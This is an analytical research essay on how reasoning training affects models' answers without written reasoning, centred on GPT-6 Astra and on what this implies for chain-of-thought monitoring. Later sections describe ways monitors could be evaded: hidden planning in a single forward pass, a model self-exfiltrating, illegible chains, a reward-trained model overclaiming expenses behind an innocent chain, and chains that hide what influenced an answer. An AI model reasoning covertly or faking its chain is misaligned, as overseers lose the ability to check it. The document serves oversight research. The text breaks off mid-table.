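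These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in each forward pass could raise C a lot. D can rise much less on problems too long for one pass.

### How many weights move

Comparing a model's weights before and after training avoids the sampling problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten released models, counting a weight as unchanged if it changed by no more than 0.00001.

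| Training | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero (GRPO) | 86.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruct to RL version (GRPO) | 68.5% |
| All ten models trained with reinforcement learning or related preference methods | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6% to 15% |

The first row is one of the fair pairs described earlier. More than 8,000 training steps left about 86% of the model's weights unchanged. The other 14% is still some 94 billion weights, since the model has 671 billion parameters. Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changes, except in the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The model uses all of these layers even when it answers immediately, so its immediate answers also depend on changed weights.

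The changed weights seem to account for the whole effect of training. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got models almost identical to the originals. One of them scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary run. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

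*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes the fact that most weights seem unchanged after training to rounding, rather than to training that alters only a small reasoning circuit. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so much smaller changes are rounded away. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with a more precise format, the models performed identically, but every weight had changed, most of them by very little.

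Both papers attribute the small updates to the model learning from its own responses in reinforcement learning. Those responses are already fairly likely, so making them likelier takes little adjustment. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses, which left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Preference training on text from elsewhere left only about 7% unchanged. Penalties that hold a model near its starting point made almost no difference (69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without).

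### Distance from the starting model

Because its updates are small, reinforcement learning should do little damage to a model's other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming set. Scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly level as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

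The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. With π₀ as the original model and π as the trained one, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log [ π₀(y | x) ÷ π(y | x) ]

summed over the possible responses y and averaged over the questions x of the new task. It is zero if training changed nothing, and large if the trained model has nearly ruled out responses that the original often gave.

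Two models can be equally accurate at very different distances. In this invented example, both kinds of training reach 99%:

| Response | Original model | After reinforcing its own correct answers | After imitating one outside solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by its usual method | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| Correct, by a method it seldom uses | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
| Wrong | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

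Reinforcement learning tends toward the middle column, because it reweights what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting. Among all the policies that always earn the reward, the one that training reaches is the closest to the start. (Their proof measures the divergence with the two models swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well.)

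The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with small image classifiers, and 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the 96% figure. The toy experiment also showed that reinforcement learning gives no special protection against forgetting. The network forgot even less when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the closest possible set of correct labels.

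The case against supervised fine-tuning may be overstated, because results depend on when training stops. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long chains of thought for mathematics. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after one pass through the data, but eight passes with the same number of updates raised it to 68.9%. A short run would have suggested that fine-tuning causes forgetting. This weakens the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

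If immediate answering behaves like the model's other existing skills, reasoning training should do it little harm, since the training usually causes little divergence from the original model. Some of the evidence may itself come from immediate answers. Testers often score multiple-choice sets such as HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of the options, without any written reasoning. If Shenfeld and colleagues scored them that way, the steady scores are a direct sign that immediate answers to everyday questions hold up after training.

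But the older skill of answering mathematics problems immediately may change more than an unrelated ability would, because it starts from the same questions as the long responses that training reinforces. The divergence also compares only the responses that a model gives in training, nearly all of which begin with reasoning, so a model could stay close to the original on those while its immediate answers drifted.

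### Reasoning that a base model already does

A stronger version of the access view is that base models already contain the mechanisms of reasoning, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, and that training teaches them when to use these. Examples from Yue and colleagues lend this some support. In one, they asked Qwen2.5-7B, before any reasoning training, how many of a town's 900 residents owned all four of certain items. The model set up an equation that gave a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible, tried two more approaches and got the correct answer, 73. The researchers picked this response from 2,048 attempts on hard problems, so it shows that the base model can backtrack, but not how often it does so usefully.

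Intervening on activations tests the idea more directly, because it can switch on a mechanism without teaching the model anything. In Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment, described in the previous section, one fixed addition to Qwen3-8B's activations, with no change to its weights, recovered about three quarters of the gap in AIME accuracy between the model's no-thinking and thinking modes.

However, Qwen3-8B had learned its thinking mode by imitating larger models, so the mechanism that was switched on may have come from that training rather than from pretraining. The result shows that a model can have a lot of reasoning ability it doesn't use, but the ability recovered here was that of writing a long response. If reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to start checking its work or try another method, its benefits depend on written reasoning, which an immediate answer doesn't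 include.

Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how far activations moved during training, though only in the small image classifiers. The amount of movement explained 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%. Both predict forgetting much less well than the divergence does. Some networks forgot little despite large internal changes, and others forgot a good deal after small ones.

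### From small changes to immediate answers

Together, these studies make it unlikely that reasoning training greatly reduces what a model can do within a forward pass. The training barely changes most weights and leaves most other abilities intact, so it has probably not destroyed the network's ability to do arithmetic or recall facts. If a reasoning model's immediate answers were much worse than its base model's, an unfamiliar format or a changed habit would be a more plausible first explanation than lost ability.

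These findings are weaker evidence that nothing important has changed. A small update can change which of two existing computations runs, as it did when 67 steps of GRPO restored Qwen3-8B's thinking. Immediate answers may be just as sensitive. Suppose the correct answer is 31, and a model gives "31" a probability of 30% and "33" a probability of 31%. A slight shift toward "31" makes the model's top answer right, while an equally slight shift on another question can make a right answer wrong. We can't tell from the size of the update which kind of shift is more common.

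Measuring the probability of the correct immediate answer before and after training would detect changes that single-try accuracy barely shows. A bare answer is only one or a few tokens long, so a tester can read its probability p directly from the model instead of drawing hundreds of samples. The chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If training raised p from 0.5% to 2% on some problem, single-try accuracy would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, but pass@64 would rise from 27% to 73%.

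Yue and colleagues nearly ran half of this test. To remove AIME problems that were easy to guess, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem repeatedly without reasoning, and dropped those it got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. This removed 12 of the 30 problems. They ran the filter only on the base model. Running it on the trained version too would show whether training had made those rare correct answers more or less likely.

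This test also needs a control for luck, because some numbers are more common as competition answers than others. A tester could pair each problem with the answer to a different problem and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer, as a baseline. If p was already above the baseline before training and then rose, training would have made an existing computation easier to reach. If p started at the baseline and rose well above it on new problems, the forward pass would be doing something it couldn't detectably do before. A fall in p across many problems, in a familiar format, would be erosion.

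The tester could also compute the KL divergence on the immediate answers themselves. If it were close to zero, training would have barely changed the answers. A large divergence with unchanged accuracy would mean that gains on some problems were offsetting losses on others. DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model would suit this test, since both already have results on the same AIME problems and the test requires no further training.

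## GPT-6 Astra's answers without written reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, gives much better answers without written reasoning than the company's previous model, but the reason is disputed. In the closest experiments on small open models, a few hundred steps of reasoning training did not visibly improve such answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Astra could do far more than its predecessors when it was stopped from reasoning in text. This was true even on problems that demand an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the reply or a tool call. D therefore improved, and not only N, the accuracy of replies that may still contain working.

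### A half-hour horizon in mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon. This is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time when it answers immediately. On competition mathematics, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Astra may use shortcuts that a person wouldn't, so this result doesn't mean that it fits half an hour of human steps into one forward pass.

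AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. AISI also said it had little time for testing, which limited its analysis.

Even so, the jump is well above the earlier trend. Rohan Subramani, who ran his own tests on Astra, estimates that trend at about one doubling a year. At that rate, the nearly ninefold increase in this single release would have taken about three years.

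### A second estimate from 37 sets of tasks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a similar result on a wider range of tasks. It uses 37 test sets from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, and 31 of these need only a short answer. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes on the short-answer sets. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. *Think Fast* had forecast a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

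The range is wide because many of the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and an ordinary curve fit put its horizon at 2.5 hours, which the testers didn't believe. They added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the figure to 18.7 minutes. Dropping the sets with no variation in performance gave 9.2 minutes instead. The exact horizon therefore depends heavily on assumptions, but the scores on individual sets don't:

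| Immediate answers | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder versions) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exams, written answers | 69% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

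Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with a median gain of 12 points. The comparison isn't perfectly even. Astra had a different prompt, which helped stop it from reasoning, and it had only one attempt at each question, while GPT-5.5 had eight.

The scores also help to interpret a ninefold or tenfold jump in horizon. With the imaginary tasks included, the fitted chance that Astra succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes is roughly

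success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 18.7)^0.55)

On this curve, Astra's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% on tasks of about 1.5 minutes to 50% on tasks of 18.7 minutes. A model with a curve of the same shape and a horizon one tenth as long would solve 22% of the 18.7-minute tasks. A rise from 22% to 50% is large, but it seems much less like a break with the past than a tenfold increase in horizon does.

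### Questions that chain several facts

Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that combine several facts. He ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on Sol, for a total of 540 samples per model, and told the models to give the answer as their first token.

Four of the questions ask for a chemical element. The model has to identify an airport that bears an inventor's name, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves:

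| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Adding one step cut Sol's accuracy from 30% to zero, while Astra still answered most of the longer questions correctly. Astra's drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, but its drop to 20% is too large for that. Surnames mostly have four to nine letters, so a model guessing within that range might be right about one time in six. Astra's 20% on the last question may be little better than guessing.

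On another question, about a physicist whose first name starts like the name of a grain, Astra was always right and Sol never was. Neither model ever solved a cipher it had to work out from one decoded example. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and the tasks as unrealistic. He gives no error bars, and he picked the examples he discusses because he found them instructive. The step counts in his charts may be off by one. He estimates Astra's limit at around four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

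He also acknowledges that Astra may not perform every step. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could find the right one from the words "inventor" and "airport" without identifying the city. Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city got longer, so it can't have relied on that shortcut alone.

The results also show that a single horizon figure captures little of Astra's performance. Subramani thinks nearly all the questions Astra gets wrong would take people who know the relevant facts under two minutes to answer, far less than 30 minutes.

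Neither Subramani nor the testers behind the second estimate could switch off Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI has no current plans to offer that setting. Instead, they told the model not to reason and checked that OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens, which it did for all 540 of Subramani's samples. This check relies on OpenAI's count, but Astra's frequent mistakes on the element questions also suggest that it wasn't writing out its reasoning, since doing so would probably have made them less frequent.

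### Recurrent depth, and what is known of it in Astra

With recurrent depth, also called looping, some of a model's layers run more than once before it produces a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer model whose second and third layers run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model stores four layers of weights but performs eight layers of processing in sequence, all of it before writing anything.

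Raschka describes two open models that already use this technique. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44 layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. A looped model needs less memory for its weights than an ordinary model of the same depth, but about as much computation.

Much less is known about Astra's design. Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported, citing inside information, that Astra uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded with a public statement about depth that didn't mention looping.

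| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information | Raschka thinks it highly likely but found no official confirmation the week after release |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable | A press account of what OpenAI researchers said | Would amount to an admission of looping, but isn't a published description of the design |
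| Its depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" | Pachocki's statement | OpenAI's own claim, without layer counts |
| OpenAI deliberately made its output less visible to improve capability | Press reports | Unconfirmed on September 5 |

The second row comes from Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later. The last row comes from TNW (2026), a technology news site.

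Pachocki argues that extra depth has the same effect whether it comes from loops or from more layers, and developers have been adding layers for years. If Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4, it can't do vastly more sequential work before it writes a token. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that Astra might have an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI has set low and could easily raise. In that case, the statement about Astra's depth would still be true of the current model.

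### Five explanations for the gain

Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, and not to recurrence or training against the chain of thought. OpenAI's written denial in the system card is narrower. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain's content. It adds that this control is correlated with the improvement in answers without written reasoning, but it does not directly rule out architecture as a cause of that improvement.

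If Astra had seen the test problems in training, it could recall their answers. This contamination is a real risk with public tests. OpenAI suspects that it inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench, a test of software attacks. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. Subramani first thought contamination was the best explanation for the half-hour horizon, but he changed his mind when Astra did well on questions he had just made up.

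The competition problems in the second estimate also provide some evidence against contamination. Astra's success on them fell as the human solving time rose, enough for the testers to fit a separate horizon of about 24 minutes (17 to 41). Opus 4.5's scores, by contrast, stayed level, which suggested memorisation. Filler text before the answer also raised Astra's score by up to 12 points, which would be odd if the model were simply recalling answers. Contamination may well have inflated AISI's figure, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

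Greater general capability might improve immediate answers, because a better-trained model might recognise more patterns, recall facts more reliably and make fewer mistakes at each step. Raschka compares such a model to a well-prepared student who needs less scrap paper in an exam. He credits Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data, and expects that looping helped only a little, though he is discussing the model's overall performance.

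Subramani says greater intelligence "just doesn't feel like an explanation at all", arguing that some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve more facts and do more with them in a single pass, and that a more intelligent model could equally have done that work in text. This objection is persuasive because greater intelligence describes the result, which could come from any mixture of the remaining three causes. Greater intelligence also doesn't explain the timing, since earlier models became more capable too, but their no-CoT horizons grew much more slowly.

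Subramani's preferred hypothesis is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once. Suppose a model stores facts about airports in its lower layers but identifies the city only in its upper ones. An ordinary transformer would identify the city too late to use the lower layers in the same pass. A loop sends the activations back through those layers with the city already identified. It can also carry far more information than a single written token.

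Astra's results fit this fairly well. It made very large gains on pattern puzzles and chained lookups but only moderate ones on A-level exams. In *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study that Raschka describes, looping improved models' multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information they memorised. But Astra's scores on sudoku and KenKen, which also need many steps, either hardly rose or stayed very low.

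A small increase in depth can have a large effect, so Pachocki's limit on depth doesn't refute the hypothesis. In the rotation task of He and colleagues, doubling the layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of rotations a model could follow. Those models had separate weights for every layer, so a looped model might gain less. The evidence has a more serious gap because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol. If Sol is as deep as Astra, depth alone can't explain the difference between them.

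**Pretraining data.** OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions changes to the composition of Astra's pretraining data, which OpenAI made to improve the model's alignment. There is no particular reason to expect these changes to help with mathematics. But the new data could also include problems that earlier reasoning models solved, in which case Astra's immediate answers could have been much better even before its own reasoning training began. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to check this.

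**Reasoning training.** The best evidence for this explanation is in the system card. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that this increase was correlated with the gain in answers without written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the correlation was across checkpoints of one training run or across different models. If it was across checkpoints, Astra's immediate answers must have improved during reinforcement learning, which would be the most direct evidence yet that reasoning training can make a forward pass more capable. A correlation across different models would show little about the training.

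A plausible mechanism is that Astra's training updates included immediate answers, which reasoning training normally leaves out. Astra produces empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol, and it may have done so during training too. OpenAI has denied putting pressure on the chain's content, but it could still have penalized length, which would have made short chains more common. This is speculation, since OpenAI hasn't described the training process in detail.

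In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes reasoning training as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. That would mainly raise C. The small-model experiments also give little reason to expect a large rise in D, though frontier training runs are far longer.

The evidence is too thin to rank recurrent depth, pretraining data and reasoning training as causes of Astra's scores without written reasoning. Recurrence offers the most specific explanation of how a model could answer multi-step questions this way, but no published measurement connects it to Astra's scores. One measurement suggests that reasoning training contributes, but OpenAI hasn't reported it in enough detail to interpret. The causes may also reinforce one another, since reinforcement learning might teach a model to make better use of loops that it underused after pretraining.

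### Why two released models can't settle it

Both Astra and the model before it had been through reasoning training by the time anyone outside OpenAI could test them. A comparison between them therefore gives two values of D1 and no D0. The difference has two parts:

D1(new) − D1(old) = [D0(new) − D0(old)] + [change in new during training − change in old during training]

The first bracket covers everything that differed before reasoning training, such as pretraining data, size and architecture. The second covers any difference in what the training did. Only the total on the left is public, and it is compatible with very different histories. In this table, the final scores are those of GPT-5.5 and Astra on competition mathematics, and the starting scores are invented:

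| What happened | GPT-5.5, before → after | Astra, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The gap existed before reasoning training | 29% → 39% | 67% → 77% |
| Reasoning training created the gap | 29% → 39% | 29% → 77% |
| Each contributed half | 29% → 39% | 48% → 77% |
| Reasoning training eroded both models' answers | 49% → 39% | 87% → 77% |

Even the last row is consistent with the published scores. Reasoning training could have made Astra's immediate answers worse and still left them far better than its predecessor's.

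Comparing a pretrained checkpoint of Astra with the same model after reinforcement learning would isolate the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI has already tracked Astra's control over its chain of thought during that training, so it could test the same checkpoints on new problems that require immediate answers. It would need to include the checkpoint from before the first step and use the same solved examples for every checkpoint. If accuracy started near 29% and rose to 77%, the first row would be wrong and reasoning training would be the main cause. If accuracy started at 67%, most of the explanation would have to come from before reinforcement learning.

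A steep climb would still leave open whether the training would have worked as well without recurrence. To find out, OpenAI could pretrain two smaller models on the same data, one looped and one ordinary, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. Testing each model before and after would give four scores:

| | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | a | b |
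| Looped model | c | d |

The effect of reasoning training is the change in a model's score without written reasoning from before the training to after it. If the score rises much more in the model with loops than in the model without them, the loops made the training more effective. If the model with loops already scores far higher before the training, the loops helped before it began. The same comparison with a third model, pretrained on the older data, would test the effect of the data.

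Matched models of this kind can be built. Raschka describes a September 2026 study called SMELT that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory use, at sizes of up to 54 billion parameters. It measured how well they predicted text and how much training compute they needed. Any laboratory with enough computing power could next give such pairs the same reinforcement learning and test their immediate answers.

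Running the checkpoint test on Astra takes fewer resources, but only OpenAI can do it. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. For Astra, the most useful numbers would be the serial depths of Astra and Sol, and both models' immediate-answer scores before reinforcement learning.

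## What the results imply for opaque reasoning

Anyone who relies on reading a model's chain of thought needs to know how much the model can plan without writing anything. Reasoning training could raise, lower or not change this ability, and some training results look like an improvement when the ability hasn't changed. The scores below are invented, for problems that require planning several steps ahead.

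| Pattern | Immediate answers | With written reasoning | Planning the model could do unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only written reasoning improves | 20% → 20% | 45% → 80% | Unchanged |
| Both improve | 20% → 40% | 45% → 80% | More |
| Immediate answers decline | 20% → 10% | 45% → 80% | Less, if the decline is real |
| Working leaks into the reply | 20% → 20% | 45% → 80% | Unchanged, although no-thinking scores rise |

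If training improves only written reasoning, an overseer can in principle read everything that training added. Pachocki describes this as the appeal of monitoring chains of thought, which could let developers "monitor exactly the capability increase from reasoning". The small Qwen3 models that He and colleagues trained on mathematics come closest to this pattern, since their immediate answers hardly changed, though their written reasoning didn't improve either. A model whose immediate answers don't improve may still be unsafe, because it keeps any ability it already had to plan something harmful in one forward pass.

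In the second row, the gap between answering with and without written reasoning grows from 25 points to 40, but the model also solves twice as many planning problems without written reasoning, so it has become harder to oversee. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained, mostly by supervised fine-tuning, got better at choosing actions without reasoning first. This is more worrying than an equal gain on competition problems, because acting covertly usually involves choosing actions.

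Lower accuracy on immediate answers helps an overseer only if the model has lost the ability to answer correctly without written reasoning. If the model still has that ability but doesn't normally use it, an unusual situation in real use might bring it back. The safe course is to judge the model by its best score under any fair testing method.

Thinking leakage raises a model's no-thinking scores by moving the written reasoning into its reply. An overseer can still read it there, but a monitor that reads only the thinking block will miss it. Reasoning in the reply is also less trustworthy, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why in discussing older models. Developers train ordinary output to look helpful and harmless, whereas pure reasoning training doesn't grade the chain of thought, so the chain is under less pressure to look good.

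How much a model can do without written reasoning also matters for formal safety arguments. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought, to establish that models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone", which monitoring the text can't show.

### Why hard tasks should force reasoning into text

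Korbak and Balesni's article is a position paper by some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, require planning and the avoidance of detection.
2. Planning of that kind takes many steps in sequence, and the model needs somewhere to keep the intermediate results.
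3. An ordinary transformer can add serial steps only by writing tokens, so a long enough sequence of steps has to pass through the text.
4. Models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses, so people can understand that text.

Korbak and colleagues call the last two steps together the "externalized reasoning property". They also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. A model might stop writing out its plans if it does so only from habit, but not if it can't complete them any other way.

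They caution that the property implies only that some of the reasoning appears in text, and the incriminating part might still be missing. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and expect fewer tasks to require text as models get better at reasoning in their activations. Astra's immediate answers have improved enough that far fewer tasks already require text.

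The third step also depends on the architecture, since recurrent depth adds serial steps without written tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that the depth is still bounded, because no hidden state builds up over the whole response. That may not hold for looped designs in which early loops at one token can read what the last loops stored at previous tokens. Hidden steps could then add up across a long response, regardless of which tokens the model writes in between. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this way.

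### When the text is illegible

Step four fails if people can no longer understand the chain of thought, which does happen. By the end of one chain that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about a chemistry question, the chemistry is mixed with stray words and fragments of other languages, and the final answer appears in the middle of this jumble.

One study measured how often 14 models wrote illegible reasoning on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Ten were reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models). The study graded the legibility of each chain of thought in chunks of about 5,000 characters. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains, then returned to normal prose for the reply. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so reinforcement learning is a likely cause. Chains usually began clearly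 and became less legible as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after adjusting for length.

The illegible text seemed to be of some use. When the tester cut QwQ's chains at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer, the model gave 36% more wrong answers. But the cut also removed any clear text that came later, including conclusions, so losing the illegible text may not account for all the extra errors.

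A second experiment makes it look unlikely that the strange text is a secret language better for reasoning than English. QwQ answered each question 100 times, which allows a comparison between clear and garbled attempts at the same question. The correlation between legibility and correctness averaged 0.06, close to zero. If the strange text were better for reasoning, the garbled attempts should have been right more often.

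For an overseer, this is a partial failure. Some of the reasoning that answers depend on may be unreadable, but models don't seem to gain much from it, so a developer might be able to train for legible chains of thought without losing much capability. Such training could also teach the model to make its chains look good. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable language model grade chains for legibility and, separately, for coverage, which is roughly how much of the reasoning they contain. A clear chain can still score badly on coverage.

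### When the text does no work

Reasoning training rewards whole responses, so it can preserve text that appeared in successful responses but didn't contribute to their success. Such text is called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs a species no longer uses.

In one experiment, a model was trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a secret rule, such as approving every Canadian. Early in training, the model occasionally approves a Canadian for an unrelated reason that it writes down, such as income. The reward strengthens both the decision and the written reason. In time the model can learn to go straight from "Canadian" to "approve", but nothing in the reward removes the paragraph about income that it writes first. When the experimenter made the trained model answer immediately, its decisions were mostly the same and slightly less accurate.

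Here the model's immediate answers improved during reasoning training, at least for a simple rule, while its chain of thought still read as if it worked out its answers in text. An overseer who read only the chain would not notice the change. Deleting the chain and checking whether the model still gives the same answer would reveal it.

The objection is much weaker for hard problems. A model can easily apply a loan rule in one forward pass, whereas the models that Ballon and colleagues tested were much less accurate on difficult questions without their chains. Another informal experiment found the same difference between easy and hard tasks. The experimenter rewarded a model for larger expense claims and penalised it for writing out plans to lie. The model learned to overclaim with an innocent-looking chain, and kept overclaiming after the experimenter deleted the chain. But the experimenter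 couldn't produce a version in which the misbehaviour both required planning and got past the monitor.

A length penalty would probably remove vestigial text, but Korbak and colleagues list such penalties among the factors that could make chains of thought less informative.

### When the text helps but doesn't reveal the aim

The remaining objection applies even if the text is readable and the model needs it. A task may require written reasoning without requiring the model to write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train timetables, as long as it contains nothing about the revolution.

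Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence for a version of this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models hard tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the details that had influenced the answer.

To find out how often a detail mattered, they ran each case with it and without it. Let p₁ be the chance of the correct diagnosis when the detail is present and p₀ the chance when it is absent. Then

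R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the detail must have influenced. If p₁ is 40% and p₀ is 30%, R is 25%. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose chain acknowledges the influence, divided by R and capped at 1. If only 2% of the chains acknowledge it, the score is 0.08.

A chain counted as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis immediately. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical detail at least 24%, and the chains almost never acknowledged either influence. The 1% threshold rules out the usual explanation for such omissions, that the model already had its answer and wrote the chain to justify it.

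Bürger and colleagues explain this by arguing that a chain of thought can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. They distinguish four levels, which the last column applies to an invented case of a model with the goal of weakening the software it writes.

| Level | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the chain at all | The task is easy, and the model simply picks the weaker design |
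| 1 | The model needs the chain to reach its answer | It has to reason about the code, but the preference for a weaker design enters in a single pass |
| 2 | The model can't handle the monitored matter separately from the chain | The preference tilts many small judgements throughout the reasoning |
| 3 | The model must spend many passes in a row mainly on the monitored matter | It has to work out which weakness would survive a review, and how |

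They found failures at the first three levels. They expect chains to become monitorable at level 3 if the dedicated reasoning is long enough, nobody has trained the chain to look innocent, it stays legible, and the model has little control over it. They didn't test this, but they think earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitors caught nearly everything, were probably at that level.

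Results from a thyroid diagnosis are limited evidence about scheming. The models weren't hiding anything, and a patient's sex is a legitimate consideration that a doctor might also leave out of the notes. The method also yields rates over many responses and can't identify the particular ones that a detail influenced. But the results do undermine the simple version of the necessity argument. Even if a model fails a task without its chain, the chain may not reveal why the model acted as it did.

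### Control over the chain of thought

A model trying to hide something would also need to control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, this looked difficult for models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, which paired benchmark problems with instructions about the chain itself, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. The share of chains that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the models. Models often kept failing to comply even after noting the failure in the chain.

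Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more post-training. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This is encouraging because it suggests that the training that makes models more capable also makes their chains of thought harder to fake. OpenAI cautioned that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

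Six months later, Astra's results were very different. Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on chains of similar length. These are the figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
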